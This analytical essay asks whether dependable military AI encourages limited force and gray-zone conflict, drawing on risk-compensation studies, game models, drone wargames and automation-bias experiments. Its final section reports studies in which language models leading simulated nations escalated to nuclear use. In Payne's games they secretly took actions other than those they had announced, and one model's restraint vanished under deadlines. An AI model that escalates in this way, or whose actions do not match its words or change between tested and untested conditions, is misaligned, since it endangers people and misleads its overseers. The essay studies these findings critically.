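Powell expects moderately effective defenses to make little difference to whether the United States intervenes or the other state resists. A modest improvement in AI safety might likewise have little effect on a government's decisions.

The comparison is imperfect because missile defense reduces only the damage from an attack, while safe AI reduces only the chance of losing control. The two are nearly equivalent for the owner, whose expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage, but very different for the rival. Missile defense leaves the rival unprotected against a bolder opponent, so Powell expects the rival to back down more often. Safe AI reduces the rival's danger too, which gives it less reason to back down. The more likely result is that both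 sides stand firm, with no particular advantage to the state that made its machines safer.

### Do people use up their safety gains?

The best evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment that American law had begun to require in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without it. Peltzman concluded that offsetting effects, including riskier driving, had canceled nearly all of this benefit. Some of the data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying, which would mean that drivers had shifted part of the danger onto others.

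Later research has produced a range of results:

| Study | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) | Munich taxis with and without antilock brakes | Accident rates were similar, and drivers with the brakes drove more aggressively |
| Cohen and Einav (2003) | Seat belt use and laws across the United States | Belts saved lives, with no significant sign of more careless driving |
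| Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) | Airbags and antilock brakes | Neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests a full offset |
| Sobel and Nesbit (2007) | Safety improvements in NASCAR racing | Drivers became more reckless, but not enough to cancel the gain |

Together, these studies suggest that the offset is usually partial, though it can be absent or nearly complete. Peltzman's result is therefore possible but not a general law. For states, Nalebuff's war of attrition predicts a complete offset, but only under demanding conditions.

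James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) helps explain the variation. Hedlund argued that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects them directly, when they have a reason to change their behavior, and when that behavior is not tightly controlled. Drivers can feel the difference better brakes make and use them to go faster and brake later, whereas a seat belt does not help anyone arrive sooner.

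Dependable military AI could meet all of Hedlund's conditions. Commanders would notice if drones stopped going astray, a government in a territorial dispute might have a reason to use them more, and no outside authority could reliably stop it from doing so. But drivers get feedback every day, whereas a government may face a serious crisis only once in several years. Governments also decide through committees of generals, lawyers and diplomats, who may disagree about how safe the machines are. Road studies show that risk compensation happens, but their percentages cannot be applied to states.

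### When safer AI leads competitors to take more risk

The model by Stafford and colleagues is directly about states and AI. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, and the winner gains a decisive advantage. Using the technology could mean building a swarm of autonomous drones and threatening a rival with it, so the model covers some forms of coercion.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up by chance at the end of each period. In every period it can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version if it knows how to build one. The most powerful version is more likely to succeed but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, such as an unintended nuclear war. A state at the highest level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

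A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets a payoff between 0 and −1. Stafford and colleagues call the size of this loss "enmity." Enmity is low if a state would find its rival's victory tolerable and high if it considers that victory almost as bad as a disaster.

Making the powerful version safer also makes states more willing to use it, and when one state uses it, the other comes under pressure to do the same.

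The next table applies the figures from one of their illustrations to two states tied at the middle level. The weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 45 percent chance of success. The powerful version has only a 5 percent chance of failing harmlessly, so it nearly always ends in success or disaster. A state has a 25 percent chance of reaching the top level after each period. Enmity is 0.3 in the low case and 0.6 in the high case. The states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

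| Disaster risk per use of the powerful version | Low enmity: version used and total risk | High enmity: version used and total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Weaker, 8.7% | Weaker, 8.7% |
| 25% | Weaker, 8.7% | Powerful, 26.3% |
| 20% | Powerful, 21.0% | Powerful, 21.0% |
| 10% | Powerful, 10.5% | Powerful, 10.5% |
| 6% | Powerful, 6.3% | Powerful, 6.3% |

With low enmity, cutting the risk of the powerful version from 25 to 20 percent more than doubles the total risk, because both states switch to it. Further progress helps, but the risk per use has to fall to about 8 percent before the competition is as safe as it was at 25 percent. With high enmity, both states already use the powerful version at 25 percent, so every improvement makes them safer.

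Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. Even so, greater enmity never lowers the total risk in the model and often raises it.

The gap between the competitors also matters. A state that is far behind may give up. A state that is only a little behind but hostile enough to dread losing may use an AI system it doesn't fully understand, because it has no better chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the total risk may fall. If the states are less hostile, the one that is behind tends to wait, so catching up makes the competition more dangerous.

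Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might sometimes do better to withhold a small safety advance from rival states until they have a much larger one. Researchers might also work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it over the more dangerous one. Ding's findings suggest that a large advance would be harder to share, which would make the first suggestion difficult to follow.

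The main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it and when there are more than two competitors, and they largely hold when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. But the model describes a competition that ends when somebody wins. A gray-zone campaign has no such end, and a government can repeat, adjust or abandon it. The model also assumes that both states know the risks exactly.

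Nobody has measured enmity between real governments on the model's scale. If enmity between the United States and China is close to the high case, almost any improvement in the safety of their most powerful AI systems would help, but if it is closer to the low case, a partial improvement could be worse than none.

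## How could dependable AI make limited force and gray-zone operations more attractive?

A leader considering a limited use of force has to weigh what the operation might achieve against what it would cost and how badly it could go wrong. In simplified form, the leader acts when:

s × V > C + q × L

Here s is the chance that the operation succeeds, and V is the value of success. C stands for ordinary drawbacks, such as spending, casualties and diplomatic blame. q is the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and L is the loss if it does.

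AI could change s, C or q, but the stability–instability paradox is about q. In the invented example below, success is worth 20 and catastrophe would mean a loss of 400.

| What AI improves | Expected gain | Ordinary cost | Expected loss from catastrophe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 8 | Hold back |
| Chance of success, from 50% to 60% | 12 | 3 | 8 | Act |
| Ordinary cost, from 3 to 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 | Act |
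| Chance of catastrophe, from 2% to 1% | 10 | 3 | 4 | Act |

Any of the three improvements leads the government to launch an operation it would otherwise have rejected, but only the safety improvement supports the paradox. It also cuts the danger of each operation from 2 percent to 1 percent, while better or cheaper weapons leave that danger unchanged.

### What AI changes for a leader

Dependability matters most for keeping forces within set limits and for stopping them. AI may also spare soldiers, save money or hide who is responsible, but an unreliable system can do the same.

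Finer control over targets is partly a matter of capability and partly a matter of safety. A government would want accurate weapons even if escalation were impossible, because they waste fewer shots. But it would want drones that can stay out of forbidden airspace, or hit an air-defense battery without hitting the nuclear missile launcher beside it, mainly because crossing those limits is dangerous.

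Leaders may also start an operation more readily if they trust that they can end it. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had authorized local commanders to use tactical nuclear weapons. He tried to withdraw some of that authority during the crisis, but *Threading the Needle* recounts that his ability to do so was limited, especially with submarine commanders. Leaders would worry less about this if their forces reliably obeyed orders to stop. But the rival may want to keep fighting after one side stops.

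Taking people out of danger makes an operation politically easier, but it does not require AI. The United States was already flying remotely controlled reconnaissance drones over hostile territory during the Cold War. Losing an uncrewed aircraft may also provoke less anger, which would lower the risk of escalation, though this would be because no crew was aboard rather than because the software was dependable.

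Low cost is a separate attraction. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites US Air Force figures of about $17 million for an MC-12, a crewed American reconnaissance plane, and just over $4 million for a similarly capable Predator drone. The gap in running costs may be smaller, because a remotely piloted aircraft still needs people and infrastructure on the ground. AI that replaced some of those people would make operations cheaper, whether or not it made them safer.

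AI might also make operations easier to deny. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) suggest that it could obscure where an attack came from and so make starting one less risky. They also suggest that states may act more aggressively if AI makes their military decisions harder to explain. They do not test either possibility.

Dependable AI could make denial harder. If an uncrewed boat rams a fishing vessel, the government operating it can blame a fault if its boats often go off course. That excuse would be much harder to use if the boats were known to be dependable, so a state that wanted to keep the excuse would have a reason to hide how well its machines work.

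### Limited options in a nuclear crisis

Tyler Bowen offers the most developed theory of how a state could turn limited force into political gains against a nuclear rival. In *Threading the Needle*, published in the Texas National Security Review, he argues that a threat of limited conventional defeat works when the state making it has both a limited option that can win without crossing the thresholds it has set and a strong second-strike capability. The opponent must then choose between giving way and escalating toward a nuclear war that it could not survive intact.

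An opponent can stand firm against limited force if it does not expect to lose while the conflict stays limited. It may also be able to make a credible threat to escalate.

Bowen lists four ways a state can set thresholds. It can limit the area of fighting, the targets it attacks, the number and type of forces it uses, and the length of the operation. Such limits reduce the chance of accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. They also signal limited aims and make the opponent less likely to respond by widening the war.

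The Kargil War of 1999 shows how having such an option affected India's decisions. Indian ministers at first allowed only infantry to attack the Pakistani positions. The foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, was reluctant to authorize air strikes because they risked escalation. A week later the prime minister approved them, on the condition that aircraft stay out of Pakistan-administered Kashmir. India came closest to widening the war in late May, while the assaults were failing, but no longer needed to do so once its troops began to retake the heights in June.

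In December 2001, gunmen from two militant groups attacked India's parliament. India mobilized more than 500,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan extradite twenty people and stop supporting militants in Kashmir, but it had no suitable military option. A raid on militant camps would have required a helicopter able to fly low over rough terrain on a dark night, and a retired Indian admiral wrote that the three services could not muster one. Pakistan had bunkers and minefields along the main border, and India would have needed at least four to six weeks to take even small areas there. Pakistan made promises about militants but did not extradite the twenty, and India eventually eased the pressure.

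Bowen identifies thirteen such threats in crises between nuclear powers, from Berlin in 1958 to the war in Ukraine. Five worked, and both conditions were present in each. The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but Bowen had to judge whether each state had an effective limited option, and knowing how a crisis ended could influence that judgment. Two of the thirteen threats also come from the Ukraine war, whose outcome was still undecided.

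Dependable AI would help most with the first condition. Engineers can build a boundary into a drone's software, and a nervous cabinet can more easily approve a drone that never crosses it. Kargil is suggestive because ministers accepted air strikes once they had set a geographic limit. But India was trying to recover lost ground, so the same control that might embolden an aggressor could also help a defender respond without starting a larger war.

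India's problem in 2002 was that it could not reach its targets or win quickly enough. Drones able to raid a camp at night might have given it an option, but because of their capability, not their dependability. More dependable control would not have helped if India's helicopters still could not make the flight.

The opponent can also undo the benefit of dependable AI. Bowen points out that a weaker state may adopt a posture of asymmetric escalation, dispersing its nuclear weapons early in a crisis and giving local commanders authority to fire them. Its rival's controllable drones can't prevent one of those commanders from firing in a panic. The rival would have to keep its operations even further from anything nuclear, which would make battlefield success harder.

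During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy hesitated to attack the Soviet missile sites because he expected the Soviet Union to seize Berlin in return. Better control of American bombers would not have removed that fear. Better control of aircraft might have kept an American U-2 spy plane from straying into Soviet airspace, which was another danger. But Bowen thinks that American officials probably were not thinking of such mishaps when they worried about nuclear war, so preventing them would have given Kennedy no reason to be bolder.

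### Are leaders readier to send drones?

Experiments on drones provide the best experimental evidence on whether technology changes the decision to use force. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) gave American military officers and members of the public a scenario in which a rival state was developing chemical weapons and had threatened its neighbors, and the United States planned to destroy the production site. Each person read one of three versions, in which the United States would attack with special operations troops, a crewed bomber or a drone.

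The first two groups in the table said whether they would launch the attack. They were told that it had a moderate chance of success and that there was a 50 percent chance the enemy would attack the American forces. A separate public sample rated its approval, and for this sample Lin-Greenberg also varied whether success was likely.

| Who answered | Ground troops | Crewed bomber | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
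| 78 officers: would launch | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| 303 members of the public: would launch | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| 1,609 members of the public: approve, success unlikely | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| Same sample: approve, success likely | 53% | 61% | 77% |

The officers were twice as willing to launch the attack with a drone as with a bomber. A third of the drone group cited the low risk to American forces, which nobody in the other two groups did. Each group had only about 26 officers, so the true sizes of these differences are uncertain. More than a third of the drone group still would not have sent the drone. One officer feared that a failed attack might provoke the rival into using the weapons.

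In the smaller public sample, the type of force made no significant difference. People in the larger sample preferred drones, but they cared more about whether the mission would succeed. More of them approved of sending ground troops on a mission likely to succeed than of sending drones on one likely to fail. AI that made attacks more effective might therefore win more public support than AI that only kept soldiers out of danger.

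Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame in which seven teams, most of whose members had military experience, planned a reconnaissance flight along a hostile border. They could send an unarmed Predator drone, a crewed MC-12 with similar sensors, or both. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. Four teams thought the enemy was more likely to shoot at a drone, but three of them still sent only the drone. One participant suggested using the drone as bait to test the enemy's reactions.

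In the game, teams strongly preferred to risk machines rather than people. This cannot show that drones lead to additional missions, because the instructions already called for a flight and the teams only had to choose the aircraft. The survey of officers is a better test of that, since the officers could refuse.

None of these experiments varied how dependable the drone was. They held the danger from the enemy constant and never mentioned malfunctions, recall orders or unauthorized fire. They therefore support the idea that leaders use force more readily when their own people are safe, but they don't show whether better control of the machines would have the same effect. A researcher could test this by giving every officer the same drone and changing only its record of following commands.

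### Does losing a drone provoke less retaliation?

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The presence of a pilot may explain why Russia reacted more strongly the second time, but the two incidents could also have differed in many other ways.

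Lin-Greenberg recreated the contrast in a wargame with 28 participants in seven teams. A fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in a neighboring ally's airspace, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The scenarios differed only in what was lost, which was a Predator drone for four teams and an MC-12 and its crew of four for the other three.

None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, despite the danger of further fighting.

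Seven teams is a small sample, but the result would be unusual if the type of aircraft made no difference. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless, the chance that they would be the same three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

The game cannot separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of four deaths. In a follow-up survey of 158 American officers, some read that the pilot had survived. They still favored stronger retaliation than officers who read about the loss of a drone, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

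When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. This is unusually direct evidence of a leader connecting the absence of a crew with a decision about force. However, the case concerns retaliation, and the drone's lack of a crew mattered regardless of how well its software worked.

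The restraint also applies only to the state that loses the drone. If a drone kills a rival's soldiers, the lack of a crew on board gives the rival's government no reason to be calmer. Participants in the wargame were responding to the loss of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, and some joked about the aging Predator. They might have been less relaxed if a drone had struck their own side.

### More clashes, but milder ones

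Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but make each incident less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg warns of a "moral hazard" (quoted in Schleusener), in which leaders who face less risk may launch operations they would otherwise avoid. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports the more hopeful side of the argument, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder," so two governments can clash without being pushed into a larger fight.

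In a review, Alnajar objects that the book never combines the two effects to judge whether overall violence rises or falls. Its evidence concerns single incidents, but its policy advice, which includes reconsidering limits on drone exports, assumes an effect on whole conflicts. Alnajar also points to the book's concession that drones narrow the range of peaceful settlements both rivals would accept. A government that loses less by fighting has less reason to compromise.

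States also shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. In one of the book's surveys, officers were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone as an equally threatening crewed Su-25 attack jet. This creates more incidents that could lead to retaliation.

A state that switched from crewed aircraft to drones might have to respond to nearly all its losses with something milder than a strike to keep strikes from becoming more frequent. As a rough illustration, suppose it flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival, loses an aircraft on 2 percent of them, and retaliates with strikes after half of the losses. It would carry out a retaliatory strike about once every ten years. If it switched to drones, flew twice as often, and lost a drone on 10 percent of missions, it would lose two drones a year. Strikes would then become more frequent unless it retaliated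 after no more than 5 percent of its losses.

None of the four drone teams in the wargame launched a strike, which is consistent with such a low rate but also with a much higher one. If the true rate were 50 percent, all four teams would still hold back about 6 percent of the time. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

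### Cyber operations and the fear of losing control

Cyber operations have most of the attractions of drones. They put few of the attacker's people in danger, cost little compared with an air strike, and are often deniable. *Coercion through Cyberspace*, by Lindsay and Gartzke, applies the stability–instability paradox to cyber operations. The threat of serious retaliation discourages the most destructive attacks but leaves room for a great deal of spying, theft and disruption.

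Cyber operations are less useful for coercion than their number might suggest. Coercion requires a clear threat and an explanation of how the victim can avoid it, but hackers usually need to stay hidden. Revealing the threat may also let the victim fix the weakness it relies on. Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* concludes that cyberwar by itself cannot conquer territory and seldom coerces, so states are more likely to combine it with conventional force than to use it as a substitute.

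Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that whether cyberattacks lead to escalation depends on the political situation. In calm periods, a cyberattack can relieve pressure by giving a government a way to hit back without using bombs, but a similar attack in a tense crisis might start a war. They also describe two decades of growing cyber aggression as a ratchet, in which hostile behavior increases and does not return to its earlier level. If so, the total danger could grow even though individual attacks rarely lead to war.

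Most of this growth happened without advanced AI, and low cost and secrecy may explain much of it. Control still matters for some attacks. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. AI that kept malware inside its intended target would reduce the risk of such spread, and a cautious government might then approve an attack it would otherwise have rejected. In this hypothetical case, the added safety would encourage limited aggression.

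### Why strong states choose weak methods

The paradox suggests that safer AI should increase gray-zone activity. Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *The Shadow of Deterrence*, give a reason to doubt that the effect would be so simple. In their account, a state with a powerful army might limit itself to hackers, proxies or soldiers without insignia because these methods are cheap and effective, in which case deterrence has failed to stop it. Or it might prefer to use more force but fear the response, which would mean that deterrence is partly working.

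The two explanations make different predictions. If a state holds back because it fears a wider war, its operations should be milder where that risk is greater. If it simply prefers these methods, the risk should make little difference.

Russia's behavior fits the first pattern, according to the group's summary of the study for E-International Relations. Estonia, a NATO member, suffered cyberattacks in 2007. Georgia, which had only a loose promise of membership, was openly invaded in 2008. Ukraine, also outside the alliance but more important to it than Georgia, faced an intermediate level of force after 2014, with covert forces, proxies and ground fighting. The group also analyzed 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018 and found that they were less intense when the target belonged to NATO.

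NATO members differ from other countries in many ways, such as wealth and policing, that could also explain the result of this comparison, and Russia may have wanted less from them. The group responds to the last point that Russia had more at stake in Crimea, with its naval base at Sevastopol, than in Georgia, but used less force in Crimea.

If fear of escalation keeps some states in the gray zone, safer AI could lead them to use force openly. Suppose one government does nothing because it worries that harassing a neighbor with its boats might start a war, and another harasses its neighbor because it is afraid to seize an island openly. Safer systems could lead the first to begin harassment and the second to take the island. Both would have become bolder, but the number of gray-zone campaigns would be unchanged, so researchers who counted only those campaigns would miss the effect.

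In the model by Gannon and colleagues, better defenses against gray-zone operations may bring peace, or they may provoke the challenger to switch to open war. The group warned that Ukraine was becoming more effective against Russia's limited methods while remaining weaker in a conventional war. In a related article from January 2022, they described Russia's escalation as a symptom of its relative weakness. Russia's invasion the following month fit the warning, although Russia had many other reasons to invade.

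Secrecy can make the problem worse. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) models a rising state and a rival that can slow its growth through low-level attacks, or "hassling." The rising state does not know how good its rival is at hassling. In some circumstances, becoming better at it leaves the rival worse off because of how the rising state responds. An AI system that works well but nobody else can inspect might create the same kind of uncertainty.

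Safer AI could also help defenders, as Schram's model of accidental nuclear war implies. Maass (2025) argues that gray-zone aggressors impose losses on defenders while using the prospect of escalation to deter armed retaliation. A coast guard with dependable AI-controlled boats of its own could block intruders with less fear of starting a war.

### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

The known uses of AI in recent fighting mostly concern how militaries carried out operations. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. This made the attack more likely to succeed despite jamming. Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than three years, so the attack provides little evidence about whether AI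 would lead a country at peace to use force.

The same problem limits what the Iran war of 2026 can show. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools were helping American forces sort large amounts of data, while people made the final decisions about what to strike. Faster analysis can let a military attack more targets in a day, which may affect how intense a war becomes, but it does not explain why this war began. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not test the paradox. The drone attacks between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are a closer case because both countries have nuclear weapons, but the use of drones does not show that confidence in AI influenced either government.

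Evidence that dependable AI influenced a decision to use force would have to come from before the fighting. It might be a record of ministers rejecting an operation because they feared losing control, then approving it after trials showed that the system stayed within its limits. No such evidence has emerged publicly from the fighting of 2025 or 2026. Governments keep these records secret, so the lack of public evidence does not show that AI had no influence.

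## Does military AI restrain escalation, or only appear to?

Leaders take more risks when they believe their AI is safe, but the chance that a conflict becomes catastrophic depends on how safe the AI really is. Leaders may trust or distrust an AI that is either safe or unsafe, which gives four cases. In the invented example below, leaders who trust their AI enter four limited conflicts in a decade, and leaders who distrust it enter one. Each conflict has a 0.2 percent chance of ending in nuclear war if the AI is safe and 1 percent if it is unsafe.

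| | Leaders believe it is safe | Leaders believe it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is safe** | Four conflicts, total risk 0.8% | One conflict, total risk 0.2% |
| **The AI is unsafe** | Four conflicts, total risk 4% | One conflict, total risk 1% |

Unsafe AI that leaders trust is by far the most dangerous case. Safe AI that they distrust carries the least nuclear risk here, but distrust can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

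The risk also depends on whether safety or trust improves first. In this example, a military that moves from unsafe AI it distrusts to safe AI it trusts lowers its total risk only slightly, from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. During the transition, the risk falls to 0.2 percent if safety improves first, but rises to 4 percent if trust does.

### How trust in a technology changes

Trust often does come first, according to the theory that Michael Horowitz sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a new technology:

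- **Automation bias.** Users expect more than the technology can deliver and stop looking for its errors. In 2003, false confidence in the system that Patriot missile batteries used to tell friend from foe led American forces to shoot down friendly aircraft.
- **Trust gap.** The technology improves, but earlier disappointments or accidents have made users wary. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War stayed with muzzle-loading rifles after breech-loading ones had matured.
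- **Calibration.** With knowledge and experience, users come to expect roughly what the technology can do.

Horowitz thinks the danger to strategic stability is greatest in the period of automation bias. A military might then trust an early-warning algorithm too much, or take more chances in a crisis because it believes AI surveillance gives it an advantage. In the trust gap, the main danger is that officers ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm.

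If this is right, states would be boldest when they had the least reason for confidence in their systems. They would grow more cautious as those systems improved, then bolder again once experience justified it. A sudden rise in limited conflict after militaries adopted AI would not show that safe AI had caused it, because overconfidence in unsafe AI would look the same to outside observers.

The theory describes a common pattern that has exceptions. Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype, and that early accidents can turn a military against a technology altogether. Software also changes much faster than rifles did, so officers who have learned the limits of one version may be overconfident about the next.

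Horowitz also argues that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, the fewer risks it will take with AI in its nuclear systems. A confident state has little to gain from a faster but less reliable warning system, but one that fears losing its leaders or missiles in a surprise attack may accept lower reliability for speed. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted to do this.

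The available examples fit only loosely. While the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted a crew on board because the plane would carry nuclear weapons. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. But Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its weaker conventional forces, which is different from doubting that its nuclear forces would survive. He describes the link as an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

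If this claim and Snyder's argument are both right, secure arsenals would encourage more limited conflicts but make governments more careful with nuclear AI, so each conflict might be less dangerous. That care may not extend to conventional forces, however, and a government with secure nuclear submarines could still rush untested software into its border drones.

### Do people trust AI advice too much?

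Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

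In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether it came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct. People who knew a little about AI were especially prone to trusting it too much, while those with more knowledge and experience were less so. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

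In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier aircraft, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for factors including AI background and skill at the task.

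Cadets also paid more attention to how much testing the adviser had undergone. They changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when they read that it had completed extensive testing, and 4.6 percent when they read that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if claims about testing are usually accurate. But the experimenters assigned those claims regardless of whether the advice was correct. A military that exaggerated its testing could therefore mislead its best-trained officers.

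The cadets were volunteers from a single course who took the survey three years after the public sample did. Training may explain their better results, but the experiment cannot establish this because it did not vary training. Identifying a plane in ten seconds is also very different from deciding whether to bomb an air base. The study shows that automation bias varies between groups and is not inevitable. It does not measure whether trust in AI makes anyone readier to use force.

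Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials in the calculation is almost exactly the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept their answer in those rounds would have been wrongly counted as rejecting the advice.

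People may overtrust AI more as it improves. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A commander who has seen a targeting system succeed a thousand times has little practice at noticing when it fails, so making systems safer could make their failures harder to catch as well as rarer.

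### Is the limit on escalation an illusion?

Leaders can misjudge the risk of escalation as well as the reliability of their AI. Johnson argues that the limit a secure nuclear balance seems to place on escalation is "illusory," and that AI makes it less dependable. AI-enabled forces leave less time to deliberate, make fast-moving operations more confusing, and create new opportunities for miscommunication between people and machines. If Johnson is right, a government that trusts both this limit and its AI is making two mistakes, each of which makes it more willing to accept limited conflict.

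Johnson illustrates this with a fuller version of the fictional "flash war" over Taiwan. In this one, neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. Each has an AI system that assesses threats and recommends responses, and leaders make the decisions:

1. At 6:30 a.m., a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese surveillance drone at sea and sinks it. Disinformation and cyber intrusions follow.
2. At 7:20, the American system detects movements of Chinese nuclear missile launchers and recommends a show of force. The White House sends a bomber.
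3. At 7:40, the Chinese system warns of a possible American attack, and five minutes later it recommends striking first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders agree.
4. At 7:55, the American system warns of the coming strike and recommends a limited nuclear response.

The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions of people. Afterward, the designers cannot fully explain why the systems made their recommendations.

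A story like this can show how a disaster might happen, but not how likely it is. After the collision, at least four more things have to go wrong: Washington approves the flight, the Chinese system treats it as preparation for an attack, Chinese leaders approve a strike, and American leaders accept a nuclear recommendation. If each step has a 90 percent chance of happening once the previous one has occurred, the collision leads to nuclear war about 66 percent of the time. If each has a 10 percent chance, it does so once in 10,000 times, and the story gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

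Johnson states that the scenarios are meant to illustrate, not predict, but also concludes that they support the brinkmanship model over the red-line model. That conclusion is too strong, because Johnson decided what would happen at each step. In a note, Johnson acknowledges that commanders might instead buy time and avert the war. Both governments in the story also deploy their systems before they finish testing them. The scenario is therefore about unsafe AI that leaders trust, and it does not show what well-tested systems would have recommended.

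Wargames improve on written scenarios because the organizers don't choose the players' moves. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which people commanded forces with different degrees of autonomy in an imagined crisis in East Asia. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, much as the brinkmanship model would predict. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. But a single game can't show how often this escalation would happen, and its result depends partly on the organizers' assumptions about how the machines behave.

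### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run many more simulations with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, than with human players. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues placed five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when the scenario changed slightly.

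Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, from February 2026, put models through much longer crises. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

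| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents responded to nuclear threats and attacks by reducing their level of force only 25 percent of the time.

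GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of restraint that was only apparent. In games without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. A military that tested it only without deadlines might have judged it safe. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure alone may not explain the change.

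The open-ended games also suggest that reliable restraint can be dangerous. GPT-5.2 usually announced mild actions and usually did what it had announced. Its opponents' written reasoning cited this pattern as evidence that they could escalate safely. By analogy, if a rival learned that a navy's AI would never fire first or escalate, the rival might act more boldly. The navy could reduce this danger by showing that its human commanders were still willing to escalate.

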